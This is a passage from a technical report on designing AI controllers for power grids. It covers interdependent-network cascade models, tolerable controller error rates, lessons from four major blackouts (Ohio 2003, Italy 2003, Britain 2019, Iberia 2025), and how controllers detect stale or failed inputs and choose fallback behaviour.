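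### Shedding load without disconnecting the controls

A good enough policy may save even equipment that fails without its controls. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014), Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay assumed that a power node fails when it loses its communication nodes. They reasoned that, without coordination, the frequency at a generator in a stressed grid may swing so far that the generator's own protection shuts it down. They generated random grids of 500 nodes and gave each line a capacity 20% above its normal flow.

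Their simple policy sheds just enough load to keep every line within its limit. In an isolated grid, this would stop the cascade. In the coupled system, the policy also cut power to some communication nodes, so the generators they controlled failed and more load had to be shed. The policy did not work when the initial failure affected more than 10% of the network.

Under the better policy, a computer first removes the nodes that no policy can save, because they no longer have a path to a generator or a control centre. It then looks for the smallest cut in load that keeps the lines within their limits and leaves every remaining communication node with the power it needs. With the condition on communication nodes included, the grid served almost as much of the demand as it could have if it had needed no communications.

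This constraint expresses the lesson of the Texas gas wells in an optimisation problem. An AI controller that sheds load needs the same constraint, and it must cover everything in the "needs what the agent controls?" column of the dependency map.

The condition barely reduced the demand served in these simulations because the communications network used only 0.01% of the total load, which is 100 kilowatts on a 1,000-megawatt grid. When Parandehgheibi and colleagues raised that share, the policy served less of the demand. A small computer at a substation would barely change the share, but a data centre can draw many megawatts. If the controller's model runs in a data centre on the same grid, the operator may have to choose whether to power the controller or a town.

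They also tested where extra connections would help most. Giving each communication node more power sources helped more than giving each power node more communication nodes, because the policy already kept most communications working. These results somewhat overstate the policy's performance because the averages exclude networks that collapsed completely, where the policy could not work at all.

### How far to trust the models

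Topological models represent only which nodes are linked, so they leave out how electricity moves. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, damage spreads along links and dependencies. In a real grid, the power from a failed line shifts to every parallel route, and the next line to overload may be far away. Korkali and colleagues note that many successive outages in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. A small cluster of nodes in a real grid can also keep running if it contains enough generation, whereas in the topological model everything outside the largest cluster fails.

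The random-network formula fits real power grids badly. The Polish grid has 2,886 lines for 2,383 nodes, an average of 2.42 links per node. A fully coupled pair of random networks needs an average of 2.46 to stay connected, so the formula implies that a pair with the Polish grid's average would collapse without any damage. Real grids are not random networks, and operators run them with communications every day.

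Leaving out the physics can also make a system look stronger than it is. When Parandehgheibi and colleagues modelled only connections, their coupled networks held together until about half the nodes were gone. Once they added power flow and overloads, without any control, no large cluster survived a failure of any size. A topological model can therefore underestimate or overestimate a system's strength, depending on which of its omissions matters more in that system, so a designer cannot simply correct its results with a safety margin.

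Ganbold and colleagues similarly warn that assumptions based only on network topology can mislead because failures also follow operational dependencies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of civilisational risk, cites the coupled-network results but adds that applying them to infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and protective measures.

A designer might still use a simple topological model to choose which network layouts to study, but should not use it to estimate a safe level of coupling. When Korkali and colleagues compared a topological model with a power-flow model, the two ranked five layouts in nearly the same order, with lattices the most fragile and networks with hubs the most robust. This test used single networks, where hubs are still an advantage.

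The physics-based models also have weaknesses. They use the "DC" approximation, which makes power flows quick to compute but ignores voltage problems such as voltage collapse, one of the ways real blackouts spread. Korkali and colleagues call one of the approximation's simplifications "not a particularly good assumption". They also say that the technology for modelling long cascades is immature, and that any real power and communications system will behave differently from their simulation. In the Italian blackout of 2003, for example, lost communications delayed the restoration of power but did not widen the blackout.

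For AI, the bigger problem is that these models assume a competent controller. In Korkali and colleagues' model, the control centre has correct measurements from every node it can reach, has an accurate model of the grid's wiring, and finds the best available action once a minute. The simulation covers missing data, because the control centre ignores the limit of any line it cannot measure, but it doesn't cover wrong readings or a controller that misunderstands correct ones. The finding that coupling helps therefore applies only to coupling with a competent controller.

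### When the controller can be wrong

*Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* argues that blackout models should include the operator's often imperfect response. They should include the imperfect responses of AI controllers too, and Thapa and colleagues say analysts should work out when and how protective AI makes cascades worse. Recent cascade models have begun to include learned controllers, but they do not yet include faulty ones.

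The closest study is *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026). Its learned controller acts during simulated cascades on standard test grids of 39, 57 and 118 nodes. Each cascade starts with at least two failed lines. After each further failure, the controller either disconnects one more line or does nothing. Disconnecting a healthy line can help because it reroutes power, which may relieve an overloaded line. In training, the controller is penalized for failed lines, lines it disconnects itself and lost load, and rewarded when the cascade ends.

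Sami and colleagues report that versions of the controller that use the grid's layout as an input led to smaller cascades and less lost load. However, the controller receives the true state of every line, and its commands always arrive. The simulation has no communications network that could lose power as the cascade grows. The results therefore support the claim that a learned controller can find useful actions, but they cannot show how coupling that controller to the grid changes the risk.

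*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) describes another learned controller, which adjusts how easily each line carries current. It stabilised a simplified British grid after the loss of a single line. Training it for combinations of faults is much harder because the number of combinations grows so quickly. But large cascades usually begin with combinations, since operators already run grids so that losing any one component will not start a cascade. A controller trained only on single faults would therefore not have been trained on anything like the most dangerous events.

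Until better models exist, a designer can estimate how much error is tolerable. A controller damps a cascade if the final loss is smaller than it would have been without the controller, and amplifies it if the loss is larger. Let N be the expected loss with no controller, R the loss when the controller acts correctly, and W the loss when it acts wrongly. On average, the controller damps cascades only if its error rate is below

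(N − R)/(W − R)

Suppose the grid loses 100 megawatts of load in a certain kind of fault without the controller, 40 if the controller acts correctly and 400 if it acts wrongly. The controller does more good than harm only if it errs less than once in six times. Now suppose the designer restricts what it may do, so that the loss is 60 megawatts after a correct action and 160 after a wrong one. The tolerable error rate rises from 17% to 40%. A nearly perfect controller would do better without the restriction, but the restricted one is the safer choice if nobody knows the error rate well. Nobody is likely to know it well for a cascade, because it has to be measured under cascade conditions, when readings are missing and the grid is in an unusual state. A controller's record on ordinary days is a poor guide to how often it will err in those conditions.

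It is reasonable to give an AI controller more freedom to cut demand than to disconnect lines. A mistaken cut in demand mostly hurts the customers who lose power, unless they supply the grid, as the Texas gas producers did. Disconnecting a line by mistake pushes power onto other lines and may overload one far away.

Errors are worse when several controllers make them together. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues searched a model of the Polish grid for pairs of lines whose joint loss starts a cascade that cuts off at least 5% of demand (*Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, 2019). They found 540 such pairs among almost 4.2 million. If two controllers each disconnected a random line by mistake, they would start such a cascade about once in 7,800 times.

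Outages with a common cause are much more dangerous than independent ones. Clarfeld and colleagues assumed that nearby lines tend to fail together, as in a storm, and calculated risk by multiplying each blackout's probability by its size. Even fairly weak correlations, of at most 0.05 to 0.15 between neighbouring lines, made the risk on the Polish grid 1.5 to 5.8 times as high as with independent failures. On a 10,000-node model of the western United States, the risk was about 1.3 to 4.5 times as high.

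These figures do not apply directly to AI controllers. A faulty update affects every controller that installs it, however far apart they are, whereas a storm's effect fades with distance. The controllers would also probably all act on heavily loaded lines rather than random ones. Both differences could make a shared software fault worse than the storms in the simulation, but finding out how much worse would require modelling it.

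In the same search, eight lines accounted for 44% of the dangerous pairs in the Polish model. As a precaution, an operator could run such a search on its own grid and require a person's approval before AI controllers disconnect the worst few lines. The controllers could still act on the thousands of others without approval.

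## Learn from blackouts how controls and operators made failures worse

In a simulated cascade, every device follows the rule that the modeller gave it. Real grids contain thousands of automatic devices that different companies set up over decades, and operators may have wrong information. Investigators have reconstructed four major failures in enough detail to show which automatic actions limited the damage and which added to it. AI caused none of them, but an AI controller would read the same measurements, send commands through the same equipment and face the same deadlines. All times below are local.

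### United States and Canada, 2003: the alarms stopped and nobody noticed

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The official *Interim Report* (2003) puts the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The trouble built up around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy was running short of reactive power on a warm afternoon. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid, sustaining the magnetic and electric fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. It does not travel far, so each area needs its own sources. Air-conditioner motors absorb a lot of it, and even more when the voltage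 is low.

The final report of the joint inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traces the afternoon:

- 13:31: The operator of Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit, tried to raise its reactive output. The unit's protection found the output beyond its capability and disconnected it. The grid could still survive one more loss, but the area now had no generation in reserve.
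- 14:02: A line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. MISO, the organisation that coordinated the region's grids, did not monitor that line, so its computers still treated it as in service.
- Soon afterwards: The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working and gave no sign that it had.
- 15:05 to 15:41: Three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines failed.
- 16:05:57: A fourth line had failed, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio.

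MISO's state estimator is a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. The line that MISO did not monitor was wrongly marked as in service, so the measurements no longer fitted together and the program could not produce usable results. MISO, which might have warned FirstEnergy, had therefore lost its overview of the grid while conditions in Ohio were getting worse.

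FirstEnergy's operators expected an alarm whenever something important changed, so for over an hour they took the lack of alarms as a sign that little was wrong. This kind of stale data is especially deceptive because the screen looks the same whether the alarm system has failed or nothing important has changed.

The operators still had some evidence of trouble. Voltage at the Star substation fell from 98.5% of normal at 11:00 to 97.3% after Eastlake 5 disconnected and 95.9% after the first line failed. The operators described this as typical for a warm summer day, and each value may well have been typical on its own. Neighbouring operators knew even less. FirstEnergy had taken four or five capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, out of service for inspection. It had never classed them as critical, so it had not told anyone else.

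Parandehgheibi and colleagues blame the blackout on a lack of real-time monitoring and rapid control decisions. The Ohio sequence is better evidence for the lack of monitoring than for the lack of rapid control. The final cascade was too fast for people to respond to, but in the hour before it, even a slow decision would have been enough if anyone had known it was needed.

Even if operators had known about the problem, only disconnecting local customers could have helped. There was no spare generation nearby, and according to the Task Force, cancelling every power sale that merely passed through the area would have relieved the fourth line by only 59 megawatts, or 4%. Another of the lines that failed was not overloaded but touched trees three times that afternoon, so reducing its load might not have saved it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) nevertheless argues that "blaming a tree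 for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", because organisations had decided how to trim the trees.

The first lesson is that an alarm system has to show continually that it is working, for example by sending a regular test message whose absence triggers a separate warning. An AI agent that reads an alarm log needs the same evidence. Given FirstEnergy's log that afternoon, it would have found no new alarms and could have reported that there were no problems. The second lesson is that even a well-informed controller cannot stop a failure if shedding load is the only remedy and the controller may only recommend changes to power sales.

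### Italy, 2003: a fifteen-minute limit and a ten-minute wait

Six weeks later, on the night of 28 September, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity. The official account of the blackout that night is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
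| 03:01:42 | A Swiss line to the south disconnects after a flashover to a tree. A second line takes on much of its load and runs at about 110% of capacity. |
| 03:08:23 | Operators try to reconnect the first line. An automatic device refuses, because the electrical angle between the two ends is 42 degrees and the limit is 30. |
| 03:10:47 | ETRANS, the Swiss coordinator, telephones GRTN, the Italian grid operator, and asks it to import 300 megawatts less. |
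| 03:21 | The reduction takes effect. |
| 03:25:21 | The second line, hot and sagging, also flashes over to a tree. |
| 03:25:34 | The remaining lines have disconnected, and Italy is on its own. |
| 03:28 | Frequency falls below 47.5 Hz and the Italian grid collapses. |

The second line could carry its overload for about 15 minutes, until roughly 03:17, but the operators did not know this. The phone call came nine minutes into that period, and GRTN took another ten minutes to carry out the request.

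ETRANS had also asked for the wrong thing. The 300 megawatts it requested would have been enough only if everything else had gone well. Its security analysis had correctly predicted the overload, and its checklist contained the remedy, which was to ask Italy to stop the pumps at its storage plants and generate more power. The pumps, which push water uphill at night for use the next day, were drawing about 3,500 megawatts, and GRTN could have had them stopped within about five minutes. Even a call at 03:11 could have brought the load down by about 03:16, just inside the limit.

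ETRANS and GRTN still disagree about the call. ETRANS maintained that it had reported the failed line and the overload, while GRTN maintained that it had heard only the request for 300 megawatts. Neither gave the investigators a recording. The procedure, which dated from a September 2000 incident in which the same two lines failed together, also required a fax. ETRANS's log shows the first one at 04:34, over an hour after the blackout. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, blamed the Italians for reacting too slowly and treated the causes in UCTE's interim report as only triggers. UCTE places the early failure in Switzerland, where a single operator was on shift at ETRANS, and says the Italian operators could not have controlled the first stages.

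A display that showed the minutes remaining, not just a percentage of capacity, might have conveyed the urgency. An AI controller also needs that countdown, and it needs to know who is responsible for acting. GRTN received live data on the main Swiss lines, but UCTE's experts did not expect it to act on that data without being asked, because the lines were outside its area of responsibility.

Once Italy was alone, its automatic defences had to make up a shortage of 6,646 megawatts. They disconnected the pumps first and then customers in steps, about 10,900 megawatts in all, far more than the original shortage. The remaining generators raised their output, and demand dropped slightly with the frequency, which together contributed another 1,400 megawatts. But 7,532 megawatts of generation disconnected in the same two and a half minutes:

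6,646 + 7,532 − 10,900 − 1,400 ≈ 1,900 megawatts still missing

Many of the large units disconnected because the voltage in northern Italy collapsed as the grid separated from the rest of Europe. Others disconnected because their protection settings were over-cautious. Five units, totalling about 620 megawatts, disconnected for low frequency before it fell to the agreed threshold of 47.5 Hz. A further 3,400 megawatts was lost when small plants on the local networks disconnected. A calculation suggests that Italy would have had enough power if those small plants had stayed connected, but it ignores the voltage problems.

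UCTE concludes that the load shedding worked properly, but *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) discusses the "misoperation" of a procedure that could not shed enough load to restore the balance. Both are partly right. About 85% of the relays worked normally, but engineers had tuned the plan for peak hours, when there is more load to shed than at three in the morning. The same defences had succeeded in May 1993, when most of Italy separated with a shortage of 4,100 megawatts, but that time the voltage did not collapse and the frequency settled at about 48.8 Hz.

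### Did the internet help to bring down the Italian grid?

The Italian blackout is also the standard example in coupled-network theory. Buldyrev and colleagues open their paper with it. They write that the shutdown of power stations knocked out internet nodes, "which in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". Their source is *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008). *Networking* (2011), a review of statistical physics, goes further and states that the interdependence of the grid and the internet caused the blackout. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) still illustrates the cascade with maps of the two Italian networks.

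Rosato and colleagues made a more limited claim, about restoring power. They wrote that the blackout damaged communications, and that this damage then hampered the computers that manage the grid, with a negative effect on the "restore phase". Their simulation models only the grid's effect on the internet, so it could not have shown lost communications causing power stations to fail. Its communications network is GARR, the Italian research network, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues describe theirs as a control and data-acquisition system.

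The official timeline does not support the stronger version of the claim. The grid had collapsed by 03:28. Three hours later, at 06:31, a telecoms company's network failed and the control centre in Rome could no longer monitor the Florence and northern Rome areas. At 08:50 it lost Naples and Palermo too. UCTE's list of reasons why 62 large thermal units disconnected has low-frequency protection and turbine faults at the top, and does not include lost communications. Six units fall under "other causes", but the examples given are mechanical and electrical faults, such as low gas or oil pressure.

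Communications mattered during the repair because staff had to travel to substations and switch equipment by hand on telephoned instructions. The second loss of data made it harder to coordinate the work in the south. UCTE judges that the first loss did not affect the restoration time very much, possibly because the restoration plan let local crews carry out its first stages without communications. Power stations caused more of the delay. Only eight of the 31 thermal units that tried to keep running by supplying just their own equipment succeeded, so few were ready to restart the grid. The last customers got power back after 18 hours and 12 minutes.

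The mathematics of coupled networks does not depend on what happened in Italy, but what designers believe happened there could affect their priorities. Someone who believed that internet failures spread the blackout would spend first on backup power for routers. The investigation's findings instead support spending first on generators that can stay connected through a disturbance, and then on crews who can start work without a communications network. An AI agent that assists with restoration should also give crews a plan they can follow if it loses contact with them.

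### Great Britain, 2019: trains that had power and stopped anyway

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck the British transmission network. Such strikes are routine, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford power station both cut their output immediately afterwards. About 500 megawatts of small generators also disconnected, according to the climate charity Ashden (2019), citing the grid operator's interim report.

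On 9 August 2019, the frequency of the GB grid fell from 50 to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding disconnected part of the demand. According to ORR, the rail regulator, the frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds and, 3 minutes and 36 seconds later, was back at 50 Hz. The event affected over a million customers, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a report by E3C, a government emergencies committee. The local network companies had reconnected everyone in about 40 minutes (TNEI, *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*). The load shedding still protected the grid, because a small, temporary cut prevented a much larger one.

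The scheme disconnected Newcastle airport because nobody had registered it as a protected site, much as the Texas utilities cut off unregistered gas plants. The airport is now on the list. Ipswich hospital also lost power, but the Sunday Post reported that the hospital's own protection, not the scheme, had disconnected it.

Most of the disruption to the railways came from equipment that still had power. TNEI reports that load shedding did not cut the supply to any track. Most trains kept running, but 60 trains of two related types, Class 700 and Class 717, detected a frequency below 49 Hz, and their software shut down the electronics that feed the motors. ORR gives the reaction time as 200 milliseconds. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* reports that none of the same company's other fleets had the problem.

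Drivers restarted about half of the 60 trains. The other 30 or so had locked out permanently and needed a technician, because a newer version of the software had removed the drivers' way of resetting them. The manufacturer had not intended low frequency to cause a permanent lockout. The stranded trains held up hundreds of others in the Friday rush hour, so a grid disturbance of less than four minutes disrupted travel for far longer.

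The trains' software treated stopping as a safe state. Stopping may protect a train's own electronics, but on a busy line it blocks every train behind. The frequency never fell below 48.8 Hz, so a limit of 48.5 Hz would have kept all 60 trains moving, provided their electronics could tolerate frequencies that low, as other trains' electronics evidently could.

The more general lesson for AI controllers, from the lockout, is that a fallback needs a tested way back to normal operation that someone on site can use. A software update can remove that way back without affecting normal operation, so the operator should repeat the test after every update. If a specialist has to visit each device, recovery depends on how long the devices wait for one, and the wait is longest when a fault hits many devices at once.

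### Spain and Portugal, 2025: the wrong kind of emergency

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage. A 49-member expert panel investigated it for ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, and published its findings in March 2026. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the last seconds before the blackout.

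| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

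Spain lost 2,010 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds and Portugal lost none, but both countries blacked out soon afterwards. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the blackout cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. In the last half-hour before the blackout, power also oscillated across the grid twice. Operators followed the agreed procedure and damped the oscillations, but their measures left some transmission lines carrying less power. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded but supply it when lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. It was still within the permitted range, but Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.

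High voltage then disconnected generators in a feedback loop. The lost generators no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. Many of them had protection settings that did not comply with the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Rooftop solar panels and other very small units also disconnected.

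Three kinds of equipment might have held the voltage down. The wind and solar plants were the most directly involved. They ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output. For example, if a solar farm that generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. The plant never responds to voltage, and a quick cut in its output pushes the voltage up.

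The rule required conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. It did not specify how quickly they should respond, and stations that missed the target, as some did, faced no penalty. Bialek (2026) adds that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support that day, few of them in the south, where the trouble started.

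The grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators connect them by hand. According to Power Magazine, operators had disconnected some only minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. Operators had no time to decide whether to connect the rest and then switch it in.

Automatic load shedding, which is a remedy for too little generation, started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It may even have raised the voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines still further and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. The panel's briefing, however, states only that load shedding could not help. Load shedding had worked in Britain because engineers had designed it for the kind of fault that occurred there.

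The panel found no single root cause. It recommended, among other measures, adding fast voltage changes to the automatic defence plans, and said the technology for its recommendations already exists. Bialek reports that Spain's system operator has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. The problem may not be limited to Spain, since ENTSO-E also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

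Parts of the sequence remain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not establish why some units disconnected because their owners had no fault records. Clocks were also too far out of sync to put every event in order. An operator who installs AI controllers should have them record their inputs and actions locally, with accurate times. Otherwise, the next panel will be unable to tell whether a controller started a cascade or reacted to it.

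### Which automatic actions helped

| Failure | What damped it | What amplified it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 2003 | Manual voltage support, but too little | Protection disconnected a generator that was short of reactive capacity; failed alarms hid the line losses | Over an hour |
| Italy, 2003 | Generators raised output; automatic shedding of pumps and customers | A late and inadequate request; generators disconnected during the collapse | 15 minutes, then 2.5 minutes |
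| Great Britain, 2019 | Automatic load shedding | Generators disconnected after the lightning; train software shut trains down | Seconds |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Operators damped the oscillations | Generators disconnected at high voltage; fixed power factor; late reactors | Two hours of varying voltage, then 20 seconds |

Most of the devices that amplified the failures were protecting equipment. A generator disconnected to save its turbine, or a train to save its electronics, and many of these decisions were correct for the owner. The damage came from many owners making them at once, when the grid needed all their equipment to stay connected. Equipment still needs this protection, because a wrecked generator takes far longer to replace than a disconnected one takes to restart. But the protection should act only at the limit of what the equipment can withstand, and whoever defends the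 grid needs to know where that limit is set. In Italy, the load-shedding plan aimed to stop the fall in frequency before 47.7 Hz, on the reasonable assumption that generators would stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, but some disconnected before the frequency fell that far.

The actions that worked best were gradual and responded to the condition of the whole grid. Italy's scheme disconnected between 3% and 5% of an area's load at each step, then paused to check whether the frequency recovered. Most protection can only be on or off. An AI controller that can reduce a battery's output by a tenth has an advantage over such protection, but loses it if its fallback is to disconnect.

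### Where a better controller might have helped

What follows is inference, because none of these investigations tested an AI controller. It's also easy to find the right action once the outcome is known.

The case for software is strongest in the Italian blackout, where it could have calculated the 15-minute limit, compared it with the time a phone call takes, and sent a request to stop the pumps in the first minute. This would not have required much intelligence, because the remedy was already on the checklist. A fixed automatic rule would also have worked, and after the blackout the operators installed special protection to start load shedding. A learned controller would add something only in situations for which nobody had written a checklist.

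In Ohio, the operators lacked information more than speed. A controller that compared the falling voltages with the power flows might have detected that lines were out, even without alarms. One that relied on the alarm log or the state estimator would have missed the outages just as the operators did, and reacting faster would not have helped. Even a controller that detected the outages would have needed permission to cut off customers in Cleveland based on an inference the operators had not made, and it is hard to imagine a utility granting that in advance.

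In Britain, the grid's automatic defences were already fast enough. The trains needed improvement, which better settings and a working reset button would have provided without AI.

Spain is the hardest case to judge. In the last 20 seconds, only equipment at the plants could have reacted in time, and ordinary voltage control would have been suitable. A central controller might have done more in the two hours before. It could have tracked how close the voltage was to the level at which generators disconnect, and weighed the benefit of calming the oscillations against the rise in voltage that came with it. But Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so a controller trained on earlier ones would have had no example of it. It might well have learned from them to disconnect customers to save a failing grid.

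## Notice that an input has failed and choose what to do without it

The design has to start with detecting failed inputs, because a degraded mode is useless if nothing triggers it. An input can fail without warning, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003.

### Detecting a lost or wrong reading

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a regular test message of the kind that would have exposed FirstEnergy's alarm failure. If a sensor gateway sends one every 10 seconds and the controller treats the link as lost after three misses, the controller will detect a break within 20 to 30 seconds, depending on when in the interval the link failed. Waiting for fewer misses is faster but causes more false alarms, because networks occasionally lose messages.

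O-RAN SC, a group that writes open-source software for mobile networks, uses heartbeats for its RAN intelligent controller, a program that tunes the settings of many base stations. A separate module also tests the controller's internal health and raises alarms. This separate test is worth copying because a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running, and the program that reads the sensors may have frozen.

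Time stamps reveal readings that arrive late. The *CSIP Implementation Guide* (Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group, 2018), the US guide to controlling small solar plants and batteries, requires a time stamp on every measurement. The controller should count a reading's age from when it was measured, not when it arrived, because a gateway may resend an old value. Clock errors can make this age wrong. If the sensor's clock is two minutes fast, a five-minute-old reading appears to be three minutes old.

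Some information is old even when everything works. Under the US guide's defaults, a device fetches its commands every 10 minutes, and a separate gateway may take another 10 to pass them on. A command can therefore be 20 minutes old when it reaches the equipment, so an alarm set at 15 minutes would go off on links that are working.

Plausibility checks compare readings with physical limits and with each other. If 12 megawatts enter a substation and its four feeders carry 4, 3, 3 and 2, the figures agree. If one feeder's meter then freezes at 3 while the true flow rises to 5, the incoming meter shows 14 but the feeders still add up to 12. One of the meters must be wrong, but the controller can't tell which from the totals alone. If a feeder meter stops reporting instead, the controller can calculate the missing value by subtraction. But it can then no longer use the totals to detect an error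 in another meter, because that error becomes part of the calculated value.

The strongest check is a measurement from equipment that does not share the controller's data path. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) describes one such check in Queensland. On an August afternoon in 2024, the utility changed the export limits of homes with solar panels for 15 minutes and used smart meters to measure their exports. Of the sampled sites that were communicating with the utility's server, 43% exported more than their limit, so a working link was evidently poor evidence that a site's equipment was complying with its limit.

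Confirmations can mislead in the same way. BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer* (2025), a guide to the Australian version of the protocol, warns that the software receiving commands may not run at the house, and that it will mark a command as received even when it has no contact with the house.

Language-model agents also need checks on their own processing. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends measuring each stage separately: retrieving context, running the model, using tools and generating the response. The overall error rate alone does not show which stage is getting worse. Output also deteriorates, with no error message, when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) fills up, so AWS suggests an alarm at 80% full. That seems sensible for an agent that reads alarm logs, which grow fastest in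 an emergency, though AWS offers no data on how well the threshold works.

### How old a reading may be

Once readings stop, the last one remains useful for a while. How long depends on how close the equipment was to its limit and how fast it could get there:

age limit = (limit − last reading) ÷ fastest likely rise

If a power line was last measured at 90% of its limit and its load can rise by one percentage point a minute, the controller can use that reading for 10 minutes, or for only 3 minutes if the reading was 97%.

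These figures leave no time to act and assume a perfect meter. Suppose the meter may read two points too low and a reduction in load takes four minutes to work. At 90%, the controller then has

(100 − 90 − 2) ÷ 1 − 4 = 4 minutes

At 97% the result is minus 3, so even a fresh reading comes too late. The controller should begin reducing load at 94%, where the result reaches zero, whether or not the link is working.

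A single fixed timeout is a poor choice because five minutes, for example, would be needlessly strict for a line at 60% and dangerous for one at 97%. The controller can instead recalculate the age limit with every reading and store it, so the limit is available when the link fails.

The designer should take the fastest likely rise from records of difficult days, not average ones. Even then, the formula covers only gradual change. If a parallel line disconnects, the load jumps at once, and a reading one second old may be worthless. Spare capacity and local protection have to cover that case.

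### What to do when the time runs out

The controller has five main choices, listed roughly from most function retained to least. The order can vary, since good local control may retain more function than a strict default.

| Behaviour | When it is right | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting or finish a stored schedule | The gap is short and conditions change slowly | Conditions change and the setting no longer fits |
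| Revert to an agreed default | The gap is long and others have planned for the default | The default does not suit the day, or many devices jump to it together |
| Control from local measurements only | The equipment can measure what it has to protect | It cannot detect a problem elsewhere |
| Reduce output | Less output is safer | Supply is already short |
| Stop | Continuing could injure someone or wreck the equipment | Others depend on it |

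A controller can also move through several of these responses in turn, as small solar plants and batteries do. IEEE 1547, the US standard for connecting them to the grid, sets out its communication requirements in Clause 10, according to NLR's *Informative Background on the Interoperability Requirements in IEEE Std 1547-2018*, a guide from a US national laboratory. IEEE 2030.5 is one protocol that meets those requirements. The CSIP guide specifies that a device using this protocol finishes its stored commands when the link fails, then reverts to its default settings unless the owner or the contract specifies others.

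The device, or the company managing it, must be able to store at least 24 commands, which cover two hours if each lasts five minutes, or a day if each lasts an hour. In that time the forecast they rely on may prove wrong, for instance because clouds have cut solar generation. BSGIP therefore advises utilities to make schedules move gradually towards the default, so that the limit changes only slightly if an outage outlasts the schedule. If the default export limit is 1.5 kilowatts and the schedule starts at 5, its last few steps might be 4, 3 and 2.

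After a power cut, the Australian rule instead requires the device to discard its stored commands, revert to the default and ask for new ones. The difference makes sense because a power cut is stronger evidence than a broken internet link that the grid has changed since the utility wrote the schedule.

Under the US guide, a device does not confirm a default setting, so a utility that wants confirmation may instead send an ordinary command with an effectively infinite duration. If the link then fails, the device will keep following that command and never revert to its default. A designer who relies on the default should give every command a realistic end time.

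### Defaults that nobody agreed

A default helps others only if they know what it is and how quickly the equipment will reach it. In South Australia, a compliant solar system can export at most 1.5 kilowatts if its owner does not restore communications within a reasonable time, according to the state Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023). Queensland uses the same figure.

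BSGIP insists that equipment must not jump straight to its fallback value when a link fails. The usual ramp is 16.67% of rated power per minute. At that rate, a 5-kilowatt inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's output to alternating current, would take about four minutes to go from full export to 1.5 kilowatts. If an internet failure hit 10,000 homes with these inverters at midday, the grid would lose 35 megawatts with or without the ramp, but the ramp would give other generators time to respond.

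The equipment in Bletchly's laboratory tests, by contrast, stored no schedule on site, so it cut its exports as soon as it lost contact with the manufacturer's cloud service, and it dropped to the minimum instantly. When the inverter lost contact with the gateway inside the house, it exported nothing instead of the agreed 1.5 kilowatts. One household would hardly notice the difference, but if this happened in 10,000 homes, the utility's forecast would be wrong by 15 megawatts. Australia's test procedures now include communication loss and ramp rates.

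An operator can choose a different response for each lost input. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors*, a manual for a power-plant controller, distinguishes between links to the grid operator, the company that sells the power, the generating units and the meter at the grid connection. Losing the sales company's instructions mainly costs money, whereas losing the meter could make the plant break a grid limit.

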